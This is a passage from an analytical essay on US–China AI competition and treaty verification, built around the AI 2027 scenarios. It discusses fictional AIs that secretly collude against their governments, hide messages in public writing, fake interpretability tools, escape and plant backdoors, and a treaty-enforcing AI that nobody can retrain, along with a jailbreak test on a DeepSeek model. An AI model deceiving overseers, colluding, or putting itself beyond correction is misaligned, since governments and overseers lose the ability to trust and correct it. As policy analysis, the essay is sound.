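These add up to 100 × (1 − d), so a settlement that avoids the disaster leaves an extra 100 × d to share. If p is 90% and d is 30%, racing is worth 63 to America and 7 to China. Any deal that gives America between 63 and 93 makes both better off. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

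Most of that room disappears if the two sides disagree about the danger. By November, Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with evidence of misalignment, while OpenBrain's leaders think Agent-5 is fine. If the Americans put d at zero, they will want at least 90, and since China would still settle for 7, only 3 is left to bargain over. If China thought its chance of winning was 20% instead of 10%, it would want 14, and no deal could satisfy both. Better evidence about Agent-4 could therefore have made a treaty easier to reach and also strengthened the case for a pause.

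A deal that suits both sides when they sign it can still fail if either expects the other to break it later. China could promise to stop and then carry on in secret, though inspectors might discover this. America could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, which is one of the General Secretary's fears, but inspectors would be little help in enforcing that promise. Once America had superintelligence, China might detect a broken promise and be unable to respond. All three fictional settlements try to solve this commitment problem by building an AI that enforces the treaty.

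### Three settlements

That AI is called Consensus-1 in both endings of *AI 2027* and in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the later scenario in which Agent-4 escapes. It serves different parties in each of the three versions.

| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, 2028 | Later scenario, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who negotiates** | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, while advising their governments | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
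| **Who is deceived** | Both governments | The Chinese government and the public in both countries | Everyone except the three AIs and the top of the American government |
| **Who enforces the deal** | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | Inspectors and intelligence agencies at first, then Consensus-1 |
| **Who gets what** | The misaligned AIs get everything | America's AI gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest | Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and America and its allies a quarter |

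In the race ending, the two AIs agree in early 2028 to support each other against humans. Each then urges its own government to build new weapons, and by 2029 both countries are heavily armed and looking for a way out. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for both America and China to flourish. They design it together, along with the hardware it runs on, and international monitors watch both countries replace their chips. The monitoring ensures that both countries install Consensus-1, which then has no rival. But nobody has checked its real purpose, which is to serve the two AIs that designed it as a compromise to avoid war with each other.

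The treaty in the slowdown ending begins with a failed attempt at verification. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests that China can run in its own data centers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centers, but the conversation makes no progress.

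In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, the American AI, perhaps through euphemisms hidden in its public writing. It admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They divide space roughly in proportion to their power. DeepCent-2 doesn't mind what happens on Earth, and would let America replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space. The AIs also write a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce the decoy and, secretly, the real bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

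From August, factories switch to chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

The later scenario reaches a treaty sooner because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have acquired weapons. Agent-4 has spread to more than a dozen countries, helped terrorist groups begin making viruses, and planted back doors in military software. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is inclined to ignore the threats. Its AI, Elara-3, advises against this because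 the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation as people do.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, yet they get three-quarters of space. They can demand this much because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small, certain share than risk everything. This is worrying because a caring negotiator's concessions give a hostile AI a reason to acquire the means to do harm. Agent-4 builds up its arsenal partly to improve its position in a deal.

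This is also the only case where the United States agrees to stop while it is ahead. It does so under threat of war and on the advice of an AI it has come to trust, an adviser that the committee in *AI 2027* does not have.

### Ways to check that the other side has stopped

An ordinary treaty needs a way to catch cheats without relying on anyone's goodwill. The appendix on verification in *AI 2027* discusses four methods.

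Intelligence agencies can use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. This needs no agreement, but the appendix describes it as the easiest method to defeat, because a country could train a model in a hidden, well-guarded data center.

Both countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips are idle. The appendix describes this as the most reliable method because it is so simple. It is also extremely expensive, because the same chips run AI that people and businesses use every day.

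Hardware that reports on its own use would let most chips stay on. Each country would register its chips with the other. A device sealed in a box with each chip would check that the chip's work complied with the treaty, for example that nobody was using it to train a more capable model. Both countries would help design the devices and supervise their installation, and inspectors would return regularly to look for tampering.

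If AI could make lie detectors reliable, each side could ask the other's leaders whether they were cheating instead of inspecting chips. But politicians would resist a technology that also stopped them from lying about other things. Each country would also have to trust whoever built the detector. China would not trust an American detector, and a misaligned Chinese AI could rig one built in China.

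Inspection supports most of these methods and can also be used alone. In the later scenario, the United States offers other countries a share of its compute if they let American auditors search their large data centers for traces of Agent-4. It opens its own data centers in return. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on America for their AI.

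For the first few months of the treaty that follows, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors stay at the remaining sites, where the high-speed cables between chips have been cut. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so the isolated chips can answer users' questions but cannot train a new model. Only 13% of compute had been serving users, which limits the disruption, but companies still have to ration access and the economy suffers badly. During 2028, the data centers reopen because tamper-resistant devices can now check what each server is doing, and the first chips that run only Consensus-1 arrive that spring.

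### What would work now

Most of the methods available today are the crude ones. In 2026, Roussel and colleagues, who modeled when each state would rather pause than race, still listed the lack of verification mechanisms among the practical limits on a moratorium. *AI 2027* gives a more hopeful account of sealed monitoring devices, but in the story the AIs are the ones confident that the design would resist tampering. According to the appendix, today's lie detectors "don't work very well". In the later scenario, even superhuman AIs need nearly a year to supply enough treaty-only chips.

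Inspectors would not need any such invention to confirm that a known data center was switched off. Finding unknown ones would be harder, especially if their chips had been smuggled, as some of China's are in *AI 2027*.

Crude verification methods might have been enough for the committee, which needed about a month to investigate Agent-4. A country with a few hidden chips could not have done much in that time. A mutual shutdown would have had serious drawbacks, but it would not have depended on any AI's honesty. The main difficulty would have been negotiating the shutdown and getting inspectors into DeepCent's sealed zone in time. China had approached American diplomats two months earlier, and starting talks then might have left enough time to do both.

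### Why hidden chips matter more in a long halt

Both sides would assume that the other was hiding something. *AI 2027* gives the example of a hidden cluster with 5% of the compute available before the halt, which could do AI research about 5% as fast. If everyone else stopped completely, the cheat would gain:

| Length of the halt | Progress by the hidden cluster, at the speed before the halt |
|---|---|
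| **1 month** | 1 to 2 days |
| **1 year** | About 18 days |
| **40 months** | 2 months |
| **10 years** | 6 months |

A side that cheated could therefore overcome a two-month lead in 40 months. *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence by ten years, in which time the cheating side would gain six months, equal to DeepCent's lag in mid-2026. If both sides cheated, only the difference between their gains would matter, but neither would know how large it was.

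The later a halt begins, the more research a hidden 5% of compute could do. At 5% of OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a hidden cluster would still do two and a half years' worth of human research in a year. Better algorithms would also make each hidden chip more useful. If they kept halving the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, as they did until 2023, then after about three years a cluster with 5% of the old compute could do what had once taken all of it.

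Hiding the same percentage of chips would also leave America with more compute than China. With 70% of the world's AI compute, America could hide 5% of its chips and keep a third as much compute as China had before the halt. China would have to hide half of its chips to keep 5% of the world's total. A rule that tolerated each country hiding 5% of its chips would therefore favor America, and China would have good reason to object.

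Monitoring devices reduce the problem because they let permitted research continue. If the monitored data centers worked on safer AI at even half the old speed, they would make progress ten times as fast as a hidden cluster with 5% of the chips, and the cheater would fall further behind each year. A complete halt is easier to verify at first, but a monitored slowdown should be more stable if it has to last for years.

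### Can anyone trust the broker?

Consensus-1 would remove much of this worry. Once it ran on most of a country's chips, it would search for hidden data centers there, so the treaty would not depend on foreign inspectors finding them. It would also address the commitment problem, which inspectors can't solve. In the slowdown ending, enforcing the treaty takes precedence over any later order or retraining, so a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running on its own chips.

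The appendix on coordination in *AI 2027* says that nobody can build such an AI today, but argues that it will become easy once people know how to align a superintelligence, because an AI that can be aligned to a set of company principles can be aligned to a treaty instead. This seems right, but people who could reliably align a superintelligence would no longer face the danger in the researchers' memo. They would still have to worry about China, and an AI broker could help with that. The proposal is much less useful to a government that suspects its own AI, because that government would have to trust the AI to design the broker.

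Joint design is supposed to be the safeguard, since each side's AI can look for tricks by the other, but it works only if each AI is loyal to its own side. In the race ending, neither AI is loyal, and they collude. In the slowdown ending, only the American AI is loyal, and China loses. Two aligned AIs might well produce an honest treaty, but none of the three stories includes such a pair.

Governments could ask independent scientists to examine the broker, but the scientists would need tools for reading its thoughts, and an AI can fake such a tool, as Agent-5 does. Governments could also install the broker gradually and watch how it behaves, but that would not expose a patient AI. In the race ending, Consensus-1 behaves perfectly until it no longer needs people's cooperation. Even the broker's designers may not be able to check it. At the end of the later scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are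 fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honor their secret bargain, because alignment is difficult for them too.

A mistake in Consensus-1's goals would also be permanent. It can enforce a treaty because nobody can retrain it or give it new orders, and for the same reason nobody could correct it. Human inspectors are slower and easier to fool, but governments can replace them.

AI could still help with a treaty in smaller ways, such as drafting compromises, searching satellite photographs or looking for flaws in a monitoring device. People could check much of that work before relying on it. But governments would still decide whether to keep the treaty, so these uses would not solve the commitment problem.

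### US–China talks in late 2026

In the real world, the two governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The alert system would let each country warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

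Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short official notice, announced that the countries would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which were almost identical. The clearest difference was the dialogue's name. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's term for AI in general, and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement did not use it.

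In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. The next round had not taken place by November 17, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the round took place before the end of the month.

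Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a minor outlet, and "minimum guardrails" could mean almost anything, so the report is weak evidence of a real commitment.

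Trump and Xi were friendly in public, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations.

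This partly resembles the bargaining in *AI 2027*, where the country that is behind asks for coordination and the leader tries to extend its lead. But American diplomats in the story ignore China's approaches, while an American official proposed the alert system in September 2026. The system would at least give an official who wanted to discuss a pause someone to contact.

The incident channel could also affect how dangerous each side thinks the race is. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent starts to suspect its own AI after learning what happened with Agent-4. A prompt American warning might have had the same effect months earlier and made both governments more willing to bargain. But the evidence in the memo was inconclusive, and Beijing would have learned from a warning that America's best AI might soon be out of use. Unless the two governments agree in advance on what counts as an incident,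 a country with a short lead has a strong reason to decide that its own case doesn't qualify.

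## How scenarios portray China and its developers

*AI 2027* portrays Chinese leaders as sometimes more cautious than American ones, but its Chinese company never gets ahead, and in both endings that company's AI betrays China. An American official deciding whether to warn Beijing about a dangerous AI would also have to guess how Chinese leaders and developers would react.

### DeepCent and its government

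In mid-2026, DeepCent does impressive work with few chips, before the government has given it much help. After that, most of its achievements build on OpenBrain's work. It runs the stolen Agent-2, and China's last spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent doesn't have to rely on models it trains itself until Washington catches that spy in August 2027, and those models turn out to be misaligned.

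AI 2027 portrays far more people at OpenBrain than at DeepCent. OpenBrain has a scheming chief executive, worried researchers, employees who protest and a whistleblower. The Chinese characters include the General Secretary, party hawks and doves, and spies, but hardly anyone who builds AI. China's safety researchers appear in only one sentence, where their evidence of misalignment frightens the General Secretary.

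In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same problem. It wants a quick remedy that doesn't make the model much worse. Hundreds of experts on both sides of the Pacific claim to have one, and the party gives in to "wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to use such a method. The company has less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had the previous August, and it picks an approach that looks fine to everyone present. OpenBrain's committee makes much the same mistake in the race ending, but only OpenBrain also gets an ending in which it chooses well.

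The Chinese government loses in both endings of AI 2027. In the race ending, only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is up to, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning Beijing. In the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote as the more hopeful one, pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup with drones leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

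In the story, China asks for a pause only when it is behind or expects to be. The requests make its leaders look wiser than the Americans who refuse, but a General Secretary in that position would want a pause whether he feared AI or only feared losing. The story therefore can't show what a Chinese leader with a two-month lead would do.

### A more successful China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes two versions of that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. Anthropic thinks prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, the loopholes stay open, Chinese companies reach or approach the frontier, and the best models make automated repression possible on a huge scale.

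The Chinese developers in Anthropic's scenarios resemble DeepCent. They have world-class talent but too few chips, and they keep up partly by copying American models. The Chinese government is portrayed very differently. In Anthropic's second scenario, the threat comes from a Communist Party whose AI does what the party wants, whereas in *AI 2027* the party's AI betrays it. The race argument needs a portrayal closer to Anthropic's, because a committee that expected DeepCent to lose control of its AI would have less reason to fear rule by Beijing.

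Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it criticizes, also has some evidence that they are less careful. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support part of the portrait of DeepCent. But a model that refuses to help a criminal could still be scheming against its developer, so the figures are weak evidence about which developers would catch an Agent-4.

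### What Chinese readers saw

*AI 2027* reached Chinese readers within a day of its release, but the coverage often left out China's part in the scenario. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on LessWrong, describes nine items, mostly from April 4 to 7, 2025. The search covered news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, with an AI research tool used to look for more.

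The most prominent item, an article carried by Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline with every Chinese event removed, including the theft of Agent-2. A post on Tencent News dropped the US–China rivalry, and another blog mentioned neither China nor DeepCent. The study also counts a subtitled video that left out the "Race with China" part of an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. That case is weaker because the video was the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, and the uploader may simply have stopped there.

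Judging by the study's descriptions, the other five items mention the rivalry at least briefly. One blogger retold the whole plot, including the thefts, and labeled it science fiction. Another called China "East Big".

Duff (2026) found a similar proportion in a larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays. More than 20 of the sources were about *AI 2027*, and 60% of these mentioned competition between the United States and China, nearly always in passing. The figure for the whole collection was 43%.

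According to both studies, writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, without instructions from the state. The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software. Duff adds that Chinese readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. The first study suggests watching for tighter censorship as a sign that Beijing has begun to treat AGI as a security matter. That would be a noisy signal. One commenter points out that China blocks sites from a blacklist and can take months to add even popular ones.

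Readers of the Sina version learned that AI might take over in 2027, but not why the Americans kept using an AI they had been warned about. Readers who saw the full story often disliked it. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and many contributors objected to China's role as the antagonist. Some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. A LessWrong commenter thought Chinese readers would see the stolen weights as more "China bad" noise and be put off the rest. The commenter would have preferred the story to show China competing with good models of its own.

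### Race, civilization and the word "race"

The academic version of this complaint predates *AI 2027* and concerns American rhetoric in general. For *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) set up daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "AI arms race" and analyzed the language of the coverage, which came mostly from American media.

McInerney argues that much commentary on the AI race treats it as a "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1993 phrase for the cultural conflicts he expected to replace those of the Cold War. One journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of its citizens. An American general said that the United States had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society", and that not everybody had one. If the two sides differ by nature, negotiating looks pointless. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse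 About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found the same framing after DeepSeek released R1, when an executive at the software company Palantir told Wall Street analysts that America was "at war with China".

McInerney also connects the rhetoric to two older stereotypes. Techno-Orientalism is the fear that a technologically advanced Asia will displace the West. Scholars coined the term after the American panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s. The "Yellow Peril" is the much older fear of Asian invasion and domination, in which people of Chinese descent anywhere are seen as agents of the Chinese state. McInerney's main recent example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. An *MIT Technology Review* investigation found that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

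The first criticism mostly doesn't apply to *AI 2027*. No character invokes Confucius, and the two governments want much the same things for much the same reasons. The second applies better. "Legions" of Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and some of them cooperate because they have families in China, which makes any colleague with Chinese relatives look like a risk. But the story also shows the limits of that suspicion, because after OpenBrain pushes out some of its foreign staff, the one remaining spy is not a Chinese national.

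Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to the idea of a race itself in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026). Xiao argues that the idea hides how much AI development depends on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source code. Xiao also argues that it rewards speed over safety and makes each side read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Figures from a commenter on the LessWrong study support the first point: 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions come from China, and 37% from the United States.

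Xiao's most original worry is that governments will mistake an AI's failure for an attack. A malfunction can look deliberate, and AI acts so fast that officials have little time to find out which it was. Xiao therefore wants the two countries to start with modest steps, such as comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms and rehearsing their responses to an AI failure. Such rehearsals might have helped in *AI 2027*, where Chinese leaders dismiss a correct American warning about DeepCent-2 as a trick. Xiao also says that competition need not end, and Kokotajlo and colleagues already accept that racing is bad for safety. They disagree mainly about whether governments will recognize the danger in time.

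### In defense of the portrait

People who have worked in American laboratories, as Kokotajlo has, can describe them in more detail than Chinese ones. This explains why DeepCent has so few characters, and it is a reason to trust the story's account of China less.

The story portrays the Americans just as unfavorably. In the slowdown ending, some members of the new American leadership fantasize about taking over the world by giving the AIs secret loyalties. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

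The best defense of the story's low rating of China is the gap in chips. *Why America Wins*, a reply by the story's team at the AI Futures Project to readers who thought it underrated China, says the team meant no slight to Chinese talent. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10% of the world total, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, puts the US advantage in chips at ten to one instead of five to one.

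More researchers would not make up for this, according to the AI Futures Project. In its model, having a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster, because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. It concludes that having two to four times as much talent would barely help China. This may understate the effect. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the model's figures imply that four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times faster. That would roughly cancel a twofold advantage in compute, although the effect would be smaller if much of the gain in the model comes from the researchers' quality.

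China's shortage of chips is real, but it results partly from American export controls and may not last. The team agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI began to transform AI research only in the 2030s, when China might be making large numbers of its own chips and would still have more electricity than the United States. DeepCent's place as a follower therefore depends on when the scenario is set.

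Chip counts also can't explain why only China steals AI in *AI 2027*. In its reply, the team writes that everyone takes everyone else's algorithmic advances and that "America steals China's". In the scenario, American hackers sabotage DeepCent, but no American spy steals a Chinese idea, although the plot could easily have included such a theft. China has a better role in the team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, as America's partner in what 80,000 Hours calls a verified deal.

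### If DeepCent were cautious

If DeepCent had stopped to investigate its own AI in October 2027, OpenBrain's committee could have paused without losing its lead. But DeepCent's caution could have influenced the committee only if the committee knew about it. With most of DeepCent's chips in a sealed zone, the vote might well have gone the same way.

A DeepCent-2 loyal to China would have changed more in Beijing. It could have told the General Secretary in early 2028 what Agent-5 was doing. The Americans might have called that a trick too, but at least DeepCent-2 would not have told Beijing false stories about American weapons.

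The slowdown ending, the story's happier one, depends most on the Chinese developer having failed at alignment. America gets its way there without a war because DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and betrays it for little in return. A loyal Chinese AI would have bargained for the Chinese government's survival, and the result would have been either a more equal treaty or a much more dangerous standoff.

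Duff gives some reason to think Chinese developers could be more cautious. Most of the Chinese sources in that collection summarized Western warnings without taking sides, and Duff argues that Chinese developers are therefore less likely to build advanced AI without knowing the danger.

### If DeepCent were ahead

If DeepCent were two months ahead, OpenBrain's staff couldn't argue that a pause would sacrifice America's lead. They could still argue that it would make defeat certain, which frightened officials might find more persuasive. The White House could turn to its plans to pool America's data centers or bomb China's, and American diplomats would probably be the ones asking for a treaty.

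If China were ahead, the most important warning would concern a Chinese AI. Whether anyone acted on it would depend on DeepCent's researchers, about whom *AI 2027* says almost nothing, and on whether they could reach the General Secretary without a free press to leak to. He might listen, as he does in the scenario when China is losing, or he might ask why China should stop while it was winning.

### If DeepCent published its weights

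Real Chinese companies have released some of their best models for anyone to download, while DeepCent keeps its models secret. If DeepCent published them, OpenBrain could measure its lead instead of guessing. American researchers could also check them for signs of misalignment themselves. In the slowdown ending, they ask for DeepCent-2's weights to do this, and China refuses.

OpenBrain would also lose less by pausing, because it could study and use whatever DeepCent released in the meantime. But everyone else could do the same. In July 2027 the American government believes that terrorists with the weights of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of OpenBrain's best model, would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. If DeepCent published a model that capable, a treaty between two governments would no longer be enough, and the committee would have to worry about every group with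 enough chips to run it.

DeepCent would probably stop publishing before then. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. A government that saw AI as a decisive weapon would have strong reason to order the other laboratories to do the same. Outsiders would then have to guess again how far behind China was.

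## Whether the race story helps to create the race

In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone assumes there is a race, and by October 2027 they are right. Some critics think that stories about a race help cause one. On this view, Americans claim that China is racing to superintelligence, so America speeds up. China's leaders see this and speed up too, and a claim that was false at first becomes true. In the same way, depositors who hear that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

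*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop. The more the West talks about AI as a winner-take-all contest, the more China feels it has to hurry, and China's hurry then seems to prove the West right. Werner points out that speeches meant for officials in Washington also have an audience in Beijing.

The charge has three links:

1. The story makes America speed up, or drop safeguards it would otherwise have kept.
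2. China's leaders notice and feel threatened.
3. They respond by racing to superintelligence themselves.

Even if all three hold, the charge does not help OpenBrain's committee, which is in a race whether or not it began with a mistake. The charge matters for people making decisions years earlier, when China may not yet have decided whether to race.

### The security dilemma

The second and third links describe a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants domination. American officials can see export controls on AI chips as a way to keep the chips from a rival's army, while Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to hold back their whole economy. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for weapons, so neither side can easily prove what it intends.

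A security dilemma can worsen the effects of a mistaken belief without making the belief fully true. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China has added 10 units of effort, and each country responds to the other's increases with increases half as large. America adds 5 units and China then adds 2.5, so the belief is now a quarter true. When the Americans learn the real figure, they can cut back. The belief would become fully true only if each side matched the other's increases in full, or if one side overreacted enough to offset the other's restraint.

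But a country may decide suddenly to race. With the corrected payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example, it should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is less than one in nine. A story that convinced Beijing that America was almost certain to race could then be enough to start a race. Once both sides were racing, neither would gain by stopping alone, even if everyone had forgotten the story.

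### Nine years of race talk

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

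In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Palantir and another AI company, Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper ad telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against letting any country build superintelligence alone.

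Researchers saw early that talk of a race could itself be dangerous. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of the race story from those of an actual race, although it said the talk also reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race was the real danger, because it would lead every country to rush out unsafe systems. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race with China could be a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Paul Triolo, who quotes this in The Cairo Review, observes that Amodei now firmly supports winning the race.

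Werner explains the appeal of such talk with the idea of securitization. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, and if the audience agrees, measures that once looked extreme become acceptable. Werner thinks rivalry with China is almost the only argument in Washington that still gets both parties to spend public money.

Much of the research behind the charge comes from one scholar, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He co-wrote the 2018 paper, the article in The Wire China arguing that China isn't racing to AGI, and *When the Chips Are Down*, the 2026 study of technology companies that much of the Transformer article is based on. Rendall and colleagues also quote his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These works document the lobbying well, but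 they don't independently confirm one another.

### What the talk has changed in Washington

The story has had its clearest influence on arguments about safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race, then write the rules from a position of strength. This makes sense only if extra speed leads to a lasting advantage, safety rules would cause enough delay to matter, and being first makes a country safer overall.

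Abiri disputes all three assumptions. In one popular ranking of released models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri concludes that a country gains very little from speed. A lobbyist could use the same figures to argue that America must not delay at all.

Companies have invoked China in many separate disputes. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and gave beating China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

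It is harder to tell whether these arguments changed what governments did. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, but the timing makes it very unlikely that R1 was the reason for the decision.

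Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's administration restricted chip sales to China, partly because some officials expected AGI soon and thought the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Trump's Action Plan has "Winning the Race" on its cover, yet he let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China again, which angered security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. If the same slogan can support both blocking and allowing chip sales, officials probably use it more to defend policies they already prefer than to decide which policies to adopt.

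The first link is therefore plausible for safety rules, because the race story gives legislators a reason to delay them. The evidence that the story speeds up research is weaker, since American companies would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

### How China has responded

Chinese officials do cite American actions. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" wanted technological hegemony and was maliciously obstructing other countries' progress. This is direct evidence that Beijing feels threatened. But Zhang complained about barriers to technology, and the passages Abiri quotes don't call for China to build superintelligence.

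Beijing has also responded to American chip controls. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and sped up work on its own chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect". The $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 is weaker evidence that China was reacting to the controls, because it was the third round of such investment in a decade and China was already trying to make its own chips before the main controls began in October 2022.

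So there is good evidence of a security dilemma over chips, but a country can want its own chips without wanting superintelligence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called on officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Any large country whose main supplier had cut it off would probably want the same.

There is little evidence that American rhetoric matters on its own. The best example is from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as Washington released the Action Plan. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was there and described one discussion to Transformer. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a secondhand account of one person's remark, but if it is typical, American race talk weakens the people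 in China most likely to support a slowdown.

China has also relaxed some rules. In July 2023 it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, but it kept security assessments and strict content controls. One legal scholar argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are closed, so outsiders have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts.

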